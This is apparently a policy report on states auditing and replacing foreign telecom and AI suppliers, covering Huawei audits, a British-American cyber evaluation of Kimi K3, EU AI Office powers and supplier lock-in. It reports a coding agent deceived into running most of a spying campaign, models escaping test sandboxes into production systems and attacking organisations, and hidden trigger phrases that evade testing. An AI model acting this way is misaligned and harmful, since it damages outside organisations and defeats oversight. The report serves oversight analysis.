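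El Kadi also cites Iginio Gagliardone's comparison of Kenya, Ghana, Ethiopia and Rwanda, which found that Chinese firms supported both open and closed versions of the internet, depending on what the host government wanted. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review essay, Chinese packages of loans and construction also fitted Kenya's and Ethiopia's budget years and election dates, whereas American development agencies required separate feasibility studies, competitions and reviews. In Ethiopia, companies linked to Huawei also built systems for monitoring communications, which American law would have barred those agencies from financing.

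On this evidence, governments chose Huawei for their own reasons, but that does not show how much control they kept afterwards. A government may pick a vendor freely and still find, ten years later, that only the vendor can maintain what it built. The essay describes the long-term result as structural dependence created by the contracts. Ethiopia's monitoring systems increased the state's ability to watch its citizens but did not help it see what the foreign company that supplied them could access.

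### Indonesia's missing rules

Indonesia shows that a country can become dependent on a foreign supplier without anyone overriding its decisions. Its government made few decisions about vendors, and private operators chose equipment on price, payment terms and technical features. In 2019 an executive of XL Axiata, one of the largest operators, estimated that 60 to 70 percent of the industry relied on Huawei. The Strategist found that Indonesia has laws on personal data and cybersecurity but no framework for assessing the risk of depending on one telecom vendor or the risk a vendor poses to national security.

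An Indonesian science law lets the research ministry audit strategic technologies, such as those in energy and agriculture, but there is little public evidence that the ministry has done so. Auditing a network would also require people who can read telecom software, and the training that Huawei gives Indonesian officials is poor preparation for inspecting Huawei critically.

Indonesia's lack of rules on vendor risk may have led to Huawei's dominance, rather than the other way around. Without such rules, each operator could take the cheapest offer, and together they produced a dependence that none of them had intended. There is no public evidence that China or Huawei blocked an Indonesian law. Whatever the cause, a strict rule would now be more expensive to introduce because operators would have to replace most of their equipment. Requiring them to report vendor shares, or to keep a second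 vendor for new sites, would cost much less, and reporting would at least tell the government how exposed it was.

### Where dependence limited the law

Dependence on a foreign supplier seldom stopped governments from passing security laws, but it had more effect on what the laws covered and how soon they applied. Governments readily imposed audits, access controls and emergency planning on their own phone companies, because operators need a licence and cannot move to another country. Requirements to remove a vendor took longer and came with exemptions for the equipment that was hardest to replace. Sweden attached conditions to new 5G licences, which worked well partly because most of the 5G network did not yet exist. A government that waits until the equipment is in widespread use risks disrupting its own phone service when it uses the same legal power.

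Foreign pressure mostly involved trade outside the telecom network, such as sales of salmon, wine, fighter jets or a rival vendor's equipment. A country is therefore not necessarily free to regulate a foreign vendor just because that vendor has a small market share. The Faroe Islands could have replaced Huawei at modest cost but still had to consider their fish exports. A country that uses a lot of Huawei equipment may have little to fear from China if it exports little there, though it would still have to pay to remove the equipment.

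Acting together should help, since retaliating against 27 countries is harder than retaliating against one. But a common rule also gives the governments most exposed to China a say in its content, and the EU's reported decision not to name countries suggests that they used that influence. In 2020 Sweden, acting alone, adopted a stricter public rule than the EU has agreed on since.

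## Auditing a frontier model supplied from abroad

Britain's audits of Huawei were most useful when the auditors chose what to examine, knew which version they were examining, had enough skilled people and could get someone to act on their findings. A state auditing a foreign AI model needs the same four conditions. Access is more complicated than for phone equipment, because outsiders can obtain several parts of an AI system and learn something different from each.

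### What testers can learn at each level of access

A tester with an ordinary account can find many of the model's faults by asking it questions and reading the answers, but cannot rule faults out. If 10,000 test questions produce no dangerous answer, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate for questions of that kind is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles ten million such questions a day could still give up to 3,000 dangerous answers. The estimate also assumes that the test questions resemble real ones. If someone had trained the model to behave differently when a question contains a certain phrase, a tester who never typed that phrase would not detect this.

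Companies also add safeguards to closed models, such as filters that block requests for help with a cyberattack. When a model refuses a request, a tester with an ordinary account cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard blocked the request. Testing with the safeguards off measures what the model could do if an attacker got past them, but only the developer can arrange such a test.

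Attackers sometimes get past safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had convinced Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, and the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic was well placed to notice because the agent ran on its own service, and usage logs could reveal the campaign in a way that testing the model could not. The governments of the targeted countries had to find the intrusions themselves or wait for Anthropic to report them.

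The developer's records cover what happened before release, including training, internal tests and accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been running them with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. An auditor could not have discovered this by questioning a released OpenAI model.

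Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that even good access does not reveal the developer's judgments, such as what counts as safe, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. Developers do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without requiring every company to choose the same way.

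| Access | What a tester can establish | What stays hidden | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Faults in the answers to the questions tried | Rare faults, and abilities that safeguards block | Anyone with an account |
| Queries with safeguards off | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | How people actually use it | The developer and the testers it admits |
| Usage logs | Real use and misuse | Abilities that nobody has used yet | The company running the servers |
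| Weights | How one fixed version behaves, and how easily retraining removes its safeguards | How the developer trained it, and what other people do with it | The developer and its licensed clouds, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Developer's records | Training methods, internal tests and accidents | Whatever the developer did not write down | The developer, and authorities that can demand them |

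### Why weights reveal less than source code

Having the weights lets an auditor test a model privately and repeatedly, but source code has the advantage that programmers can read its steps. HCSEC's engineers could therefore search Huawei's code for OpenSSL and count the unsafe memory commands. If a program for assessing loans contains a rule that rejects applicants over 70, a reader can find that rule in the code.

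A model that has learned the same rule from past decisions has no line of code that states it. It produces each answer through multiplications and additions involving billions or trillions of weights, and any one weight contributes to many unrelated behaviours. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to particular ideas, but they cannot yet list everything it would do. So even an auditor who has the weights learns about the model's behaviour mostly by running tests.

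Weights make one part of the audit easier. HCSEC spent years trying to establish binary equivalence between Huawei's source code and its working software, whereas a checksum can show in minutes whether two copies of a weights file are identical. But to confirm that a foreign company's server is running the same file, the auditor needs to compute the checksum there with trusted tools. The intruders in Athens probably tampered with this kind of check.

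It is much harder to confirm that a model's weights came from the data and methods the developer describes. An auditor would have to repeat the training, which is far too expensive for a frontier model and would probably not produce the same weights.

### Updates that testers never see

The company behind a closed model also adds hidden instructions, filters and tools around the weights. It can change these as easily as the model itself, often without telling anyone. British operators knew when they were installing a new version of Huawei's software, but a ministry using a model served from abroad may get no warning of a change. If the ministry tests the model in March and the company changes a filter in April, the March results are for a different system from the one the ministry is now using.

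The ministry could repeat a fixed set of questions and compare the results, but small changes are easy to miss. Suppose the model fails 2 percent of the questions before an update and 4 percent afterwards. The ministry would have to ask about 1,100 questions each time to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. It would also have to write new questions occasionally, since the company can see the old ones in its logs.

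A contract can require the company to give notice of updates or keep an old version available, but the buyer then relies on the company to comply. Published weights avoid this problem because users can keep their own copy of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes open-weight models as a "dependable base" for their users.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

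On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. A week after the release, UK AISI and the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported on the model's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

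The agencies published their results before the weights were due to be released. They did not explain how they accessed the model, but said that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" led them to run only some of their cyber tests. This suggests that they used a copy on someone else's servers, perhaps Moonshot's. If the servers were Moonshot's, the company could have recorded the tests, which may be one reason the agencies ran fewer of them, though nothing public confirms this.

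One of the two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. The benchmark measures how far the model gets, from triggering a crash to running its own code on the target, the most serious outcome.

The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking into all of it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model initial access to the network and a limit of 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt.

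| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks in which the model ran its own code, out of 41 | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins, out of 10 attempts | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the strongest |

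Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the American models but ahead of the earlier open-weight leader. Its one complete break-in in ten attempts shows that it can do the whole task, but not how often. If the attempts were independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

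The agencies tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards off, while the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the scores are a reasonable comparison of ability. They are a worse guide to how much help an attacker could get, because a criminal with an ordinary account for an American model would probably get less help than its score suggests, while one using Kimi K3 could expect roughly what the agencies measured.

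Britain and the United States had less control over tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 than over tests of American models, even though neither had bought it as infrastructure. American developers could remove safeguards for testers they trusted, but Moonshot, which made Kimi K3, may have offered the two governments' agencies only what its customers received.

The United States competes with China in AI and has an interest in how people see Chinese models. But outsiders can check part of this assessment, unlike the unpublished review of Papua New Guinea's data centre. ExploitBench is public, and Moonshot has since released the model's weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies updated their assessment on 12 August, but it still contains only the limited set of tests.

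### Europe's wait for Mythos

UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026 and found that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). European Union bodies had to wait until September to test a Mythos model. Both Britain and the EU are foreign customers of an American company, so comparing them can help show what gives a recipient access.

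The EU's difficulties began before the American government became involved. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model. A Commission spokesman said the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

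At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations test Mythos before a wider release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described ENISA as the first EU body to get the model. The American export order of June then restricted foreign access. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and promised to intensify its talks with the company. American export rules had similarly threatened Britain's audit of Huawei in 2020, even though the equipment was Chinese.

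By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and had already received OpenAI's latest models, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The new legal powers may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but the Commission attributed the agreement to "constructive engagement". ENISA is a cybersecurity agency and does not enforce the EU's AI law. The announcement did not specify whether ENISA could switch off the model's safeguards or how long its access would last.

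Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI law and still got access months earlier. One likely reason is that UK AISI had been measuring models' hacking skills since 2023. A developer can benefit from showing a dangerous model to experienced testers, who may find problems that its own staff missed. But access that depends on goodwill can end when the developer or its government changes its mind.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

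The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU. Unlike telecom regulators, the EU therefore does not need a local operator to put pressure on.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers in order of severity. The office can demand documents and information, evaluate the model itself, and require the company to make changes. In the most serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

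Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. It can evaluate a model to check whether the company is following the rules, but only if the information it has obtained is insufficient. It can also evaluate the most advanced models to investigate risks to the whole EU, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

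Once the European Commission has grounds for an evaluation, it can demand unusually broad access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers began, covers ordinary queries, source code, weights and the servers that host the model. Testers may also inspect and alter the state of the system while they interact with it. The Commission can request any access that the company's own employees have.

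Two of the practical rules address ways a company could weaken a test without openly refusing it. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the model, because a slow connection could make a long test impractical. Ten attempts at a test like The Last Ones could use a billion tokens, which would take nearly 12 days at 1,000 tokens a second. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the company could learn the questions and prepare the model for the next round.

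The Commission can also hire outside experts, but it has to consider their independence, including any contracts with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement protects the evaluation but may rule out some of the most knowledgeable experts. Christoph thinks the pool of qualified independent evaluators is already very small.

The AI Office has few testers of its own. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Across the whole office, 40 of 140 staff worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. HCSEC had 38 staff at the end of 2018 to examine one company's products. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. A panel of 60 independent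 scientists also supports the office, and people who work for AI companies can report violations to the office confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office has started by requesting information from companies. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models may pose the largest risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Few other authorities could get answers from so many foreign suppliers at once.

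That autumn the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's accidents. By then Anthropic had also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

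These questions are about what the developers recorded, and the EU still has to judge whether the answers are complete. Uuk also describes an open letter in which European civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

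In early December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). There is no public sign that the office has used its power to evaluate a model.

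An investigation may also run into a legal limit, because the AI Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers them. If they are right, the EU's powers would be weakest over records of laboratory accidents, and outside testers have no other way to discover those accidents.

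Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, according to Martino Lena. HCSEC, which Huawei paid for and GCHQ supervised, is a partial precedent. But it was based in England and could not see Huawei's development process properly until the company changed that process. A team inside an American laboratory would be closer to the process, but would probably need the consent of the company and, for the most sensitive models, the American government.

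### Does hosting the model at home help?

Governments that want more control over foreign AI often ask for the servers to be in their own country. Woodward and Rogoyski count control over inference (running a trained model to produce answers) among the kinds of sovereignty smaller states can realistically achieve. Locating the servers in the country is not enough for this control, since a foreign company's staff may still administer them.

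If a foreign company hosts the model locally, a court can order the staff on site to preserve the logs, and inspectors can watch how much data leaves the building and where it goes. Inspectors may still be unable to read encrypted traffic or the encrypted weights on the disks. Papua New Guinea's government data centre was in the capital, yet the 2020 review found that its security settings would not detect someone connecting from outside.

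Hosting a model in a domestic data centre doesn't give an auditor the developer's records or a version with the safeguards off. A government has to obtain those by contract or by law, wherever the servers are. The EU can write rules that let it demand access to the hosting infrastructure, without requiring the company to move it to Europe, because companies want to sell there. A smaller country may have less bargaining power, so its best chance to insist on logs, notice of updates and a right to test each version is probably before it signs the contract for a data centre.

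The improvement is larger if the recipient's own staff run the servers, because they can keep a fixed version, record every query and limit what the model can reach. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term danger from AI hacking comes from poor containment, and that an organisation can practise it without owning a frontier model. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for its users and recommends setting explicit limits. A local auditor can check those limits by trying to break them, much as HCSEC did when it rebuilt parts of British operators' networks.

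### What open weights add and remove

Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, any government or university could test the model without asking the company's permission or showing it the test questions. Different teams could also repeat each other's tests on the same version. HCSEC was in a weaker position because, for its first six years, Huawei decided which code the British received.

Testers need expensive equipment. At one byte per parameter, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes. A high-end AI chip might have 192 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 15 of them just to load the model. A ministry without such machines could rent them from a cloud company, which might be foreign, or rely on results from a better-equipped government. Britain's technology secretary said in April that many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI's work. Countries that use its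 findings would be relying on a foreign auditor, as Papua New Guinea did.

UK AISI has consistently found that the most capable models are closed. A recipient state can therefore thoroughly examine an open model like Kimi K3, which anyone can test, while knowing much less about the more powerful closed models that its companies use every day.

Open weights also make a model's use harder to monitor, because the developer receives no logs. This privacy helps hospitals protect patient records, but it also helps criminals. A user can retrain a copy until its remaining safeguards disappear, so a government learns little about that copy by testing the original. If the group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI company would have had logs of the campaign, and investigators would have had to work from traces left in the networks of the roughly 30 targets.

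## Replacing a foreign AI supplier

A government that finds a serious fault in a foreign model, or stops trusting the company behind it, needs a replacement. How long the change takes depends on which layer of the AI stack it has to replace. An engineer may be able to change the model behind a simple chatbot by editing one line of code, while a new data centre takes years to build. The best-documented replacement so far happened inside the supplier's own country, when the US Department of Defense stopped using Anthropic's Claude in 2026.

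### How long the Pentagon took

The Pentagon used Claude to analyse intelligence data through Maven, a system run by the software company Palantir, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. It planned to remove all Anthropic products by the end of August but took until early October, about eight months after the designation. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

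Most of the work moved sooner. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent had moved and that Maven had changed over months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said relying on a single model had been a mistake, and the Pentagon now uses several. Palantir's technology chief said the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy, and there is no public figure for its cost.

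By the harm formula, the Pentagon's harm was small, little more than the replacement cost, because Claude kept working while engineers moved each system. A sudden cut-off in February would have done more harm. Suppose going without the model caused a loss of 10 a month, as in the invented example, and systems came back at an even rate over eight months. The loss would average 5 a month, or 40 in total, plus the replacement cost. The invented phone network with no fallback lost 240 while it waited.

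The figure of 40 is probably too high, since engineers would have worked faster in an emergency. But eight months is much longer than the one month allowed for replacing a model in the invented example. The Pentagon also had other American suppliers willing to work on its classified systems, which a small country's ministry might not have.

### Applications and prompts

Programs usually reach a model by sending text to a server in a standard format. Many providers accept the same format, so a routing service such as OpenRouter can pass a request to any of them. Liao explains in *China's Token Exports Are Exploding* that the developer picks the model by putting its name in the request.

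Companies switch AI suppliers, often to save money. The startup Lindy AI said that moving from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's cut its running costs by 90 percent, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. Quartz reports that the coding company Cursor built a product on Moonshot's Kimi that cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and it describes buyers as treating a model's nationality as secondary. The 60 percent share in eWeek's title probably overstates how freely ordinary companies switch, because OpenRouter's customers have already chosen a service that makes switching easy.

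Checking the new model takes longer than connecting it. Instructions written for one model may work less well with another. A ministry would need a large set of test questions for each kind of task to notice a small rise in errors, as it would after an update.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using other software, are harder to replace. An organisation has to connect a new agent to its email, files and databases, decide again what it may do, and test what happens when it makes a mistake. One American official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect a model to an inbox. Much of that difference comes from the tools around the model. An organisation that has built its work around one provider's agents could therefore change the model quickly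 but lose most of the benefit until it had rebuilt the tools.

### The model and the company that runs it

A customer using an open-weight model can change the company that runs the servers and keep the same model and instructions. According to Bresnick, at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offered DeepSeek's latest model in November 2026.

Using a different cloud does not help if the developer of a closed model has to withdraw it. When Anthropic disabled two models in June 2026, customers who used them through other companies' clouds lost access at the same time, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

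### Cloud services

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the world's cloud market. Leaving a cloud provider means moving stored data, rebuilding access controls, and replacing any of the provider's tools that the applications rely on. The EU's Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, gives customers a right to switch. After at most two months' notice, the old provider normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify why 30 days is technically unfeasible. Even with these legal limits, a ministry might need much longer to get its applications working properly on the new cloud.

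One reason to replace an American supplier is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities compel companies with headquarters in the United States to hand over data, even if it is stored abroad. Chatham House reports growing concern about the law among American allies, including in a Canadian government paper of November 2025. Moving the data to an American company's data centre in Canada would not put it beyond the law's reach. Moving it to a Canadian company might, but that company would probably still be using American chips.

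### Chips and their software

AI chips have the fewest alternative suppliers. American companies, mainly Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design nearly all the AI chips now in data centres, according to Bresnick, and China cannot make enough for its own companies. A buyer that replaced Nvidia with AMD would still depend on the United States.

Even changing from one American chip to another takes work, because programmers have spent years tuning AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. They may have to replace the parts of a program that rely on it, then check that the program is still fast and accurate. A May 2026 survey of the 4,000 most-downloaded open models, Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, found that many leading American and Chinese developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips. Google's chips were used mostly by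 Google. Zhipu was the only notable laboratory recorded as using Huawei's Ascend chips, though others may have used them without disclosing it.

This evidence concerns training, which is more demanding than running a finished model. Inside China, Chinese models increasingly run on Chinese chips, while foreign data centres run them on Nvidia's. The same family of models can therefore run on either, though a country that wanted to stop using Nvidia would still have to find another supplier with enough chips to sell.

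### Power and buildings

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs almost US$40 billion, and arranging new power and cooling can take years. But a country that already has a data centre can usually keep the building and its power supply when it changes the chips or the cloud company, much as a phone company keeps its masts when it changes radios. The chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so the owner will soon want to replace them anyway.

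The cost is greatest for a state that has used models hosted abroad and wants to host them domestically. It may also need foreign suppliers to generate the power. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* counts gas turbine manufacturers as part of the AI stack, along with the makers of ordinary chips and telecom equipment.

### Does buying one layer tie a country to the rest?

The American AI Exports Program offers foreign buyers chips, models and other layers of AI technology as a package. According to *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the program is based on the idea that if American firms build the world's AI infrastructure, America can help shape the standards, markets and governance of AI.

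The link between chips and models is weaker than this suggests. American-owned data centres full of American chips rent computing power to companies that offer Chinese models to users around the world. Bresnick calls this a contradiction in Washington's plans, because selling infrastructure helps the competitors of American model developers. Nvidia also publishes resources to help customers run Chinese models on its chips. Some of the money reaches China too, because Moonshot requires companies that offer Kimi K3 to negotiate terms with it once their annual sales exceed US$20 million.

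Governments mix their suppliers too. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to American technology, yet at least one Emirati project uses Alibaba's Qwen as its base model. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that Qwen also appears in government-backed projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand and Uganda. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a US congressional commission on China, attributes the spread of Chinese models largely to permissive licences and low prices, advantages that American chips do not offset.

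Switching to a Chinese model does not free a country from American chips, though. A ministry might replace an American chatbot with Qwen and host it in a national data centre, but if the United States stopped selling chips, the ministry could not expand the data centre or, eventually, repair it. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes the same dependence in the American export programme, where partner countries decide how to configure their systems and what rules to apply, but the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American or under American control.

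Lock-in is more plausible when one company supplies several layers. Suppose a government buys its cloud, model and agents from one provider, and the agents rely on that cloud's records of who may open which file. Replacing the model would mean rebuilding the agents and perhaps leaving the cloud, so the government would face most of the switching costs at once. A long contract with a minimum payment would add to those costs. The Pentagon's missed deadline is some evidence for this kind of lock-in. But the American programme only opened for applications in April 2026, so no country has tried to leave one of its packages after years of use.

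### Running an open-weight model at home

The most direct fallback is to store a copy of an open-weight model and have enough chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regularly testing the switch to that model. They advise against relying on a company that hosts open models, since its service can shut down as easily as the original supplier's.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at US$3 billion to US$5 billion, or US$30,000 to US$50,000 per chip including its share of the other equipment. At that price, 64 chips would cost roughly US$2 million to US$3 million. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip, and one installation could not serve a whole government. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic system for sensitive government work and essential services would cost from tens of millions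 to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Many small states could afford this, although they would have to keep paying running costs and the salaries of people who can operate the system.

A fallback model can be useful without matching the best models. Switzerland trained its own open model, Apertus, which is far less capable than the leading ones. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, a task it does better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS. Defending networks against hackers is more demanding, since a weaker model can sort records and review code, but attackers may be using a better one.

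### Contracts with several suppliers

A government can also pay for more than one model from the start. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different supplier states, plus an open-weight fallback. They also recommend contracts that require suppliers to give notice before ending a service and to help with the transition. The United States itself is taking a similar approach. In June 2026 the US president directed national-security agencies, in a memorandum, to use models from a range of suppliers.

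The risks a second supplier covers depend on where it is based. Another American company would protect a foreign government against a bankruptcy or a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, but it might not help if Washington restricted every advanced model at once. Covering that risk would take a supplier from another country, which at the frontier usually means China, since the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. Some governments would consider a Chinese supplier a bigger risk than an American restriction, and for them the stored open-weight model matters more.

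A contract with a second supplier saves little time if nobody has adapted the applications to its model or tested them with it. Using both suppliers regularly costs more, but it lets staff find out what breaks while they can still go back to the first.

### Sharing computers with other countries

Small states can pool their money. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. The University of Cape Town leads a far smaller project for African researchers. That project has an infrastructure grant of about US$4.2 million and aims to serve 300 users at five or more institutions by its third year, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. At US$30,000 to US$50,000 per chip, the whole grant would buy about 85 to 140 chips, enough for one or two installations of Kimi K3.

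Shared computers suit research and training better than emergencies. If all members lost access to the same American model at once, they would all need the shared machines, and the host country might put its own ministries first. Members would need to agree on priorities beforehand. The EU's gigafactories would also use imported chips, so pooling makes the chips more affordable but doesn't change who supplies them.

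### Training a national model

Almost no state can afford to train a frontier model from scratch. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and a single model could cost US$1 billion to US$3 billion by late 2027. But the computing power needed for any fixed level of ability halves about every eight months. If training a frontier model costs 100 today, in two years a model of the same ability would cost about 12.5 at constant computing prices, while a new frontier model would cost about 1,200. A determined state can therefore afford to build an older model, but it falls further behind the leaders as the cost of frontier models rises.

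South Korea has gone further than most. A group led by the phone company SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Kimi K3, and published the weights. Training took about 73 days and used up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. The government has budgeted a record 9.4 trillion won, roughly US$6 billion, for AI next year, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*. That is less than a sixth of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre. Britain has more modest aims. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, compared with 130 to 180 for a frontier cluster, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the government does not claim in official documents to be buying equality with the leaders.

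Adapting someone else's open model is much cheaper, at less than US$10 million per model. Most countries that disclose a base model have done this, and 14 of those 25 projects use Meta's Llama.

### What "sovereign" projects have achieved

By June 2026, CNAS had counted 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. The count includes plans as well as working systems, and 40 percent of the countries have only one project. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the publicly disclosed funding, which includes both announced money and money already spent. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* found that many projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

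More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have at least one foreign partner, usually an American one, and Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. In CNAS's view, a national data centre built to escape American cloud companies only moves the dependence to another layer. This is true in that the supplier state can still refuse new sales. But the move can be worthwhile, because a country that owns its chips and stores a model can keep running it for a time after a cut-off, unlike a customer of a foreign cloud.

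Governments that buy "sovereign" AI may also get less independence than the label suggests. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud, with a budget of US$3.54 billion, keeps government data in the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates it on Nvidia chips. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that companies selling "sovereign" products can define sovereignty on their own terms, and compare this with the concessions that gave foreign oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because oil companies came for a resource already in the ground, while AI companies bring the product with them.

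Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy documents and found that governments tended to name finished models and large investments but overlook the materials, packaging and networking hardware they depend on.

### If China stops publishing weights

Many of the fallbacks above rely on companies in China, which make the strongest open-weight models. The Chinese government could stop the release of these models. In July 2026, officials discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Analysts quoted that month in Shen's *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) thought regulation might change soon.

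It had not come by late July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. In a speech that month, Xi Jinping called for more open source but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

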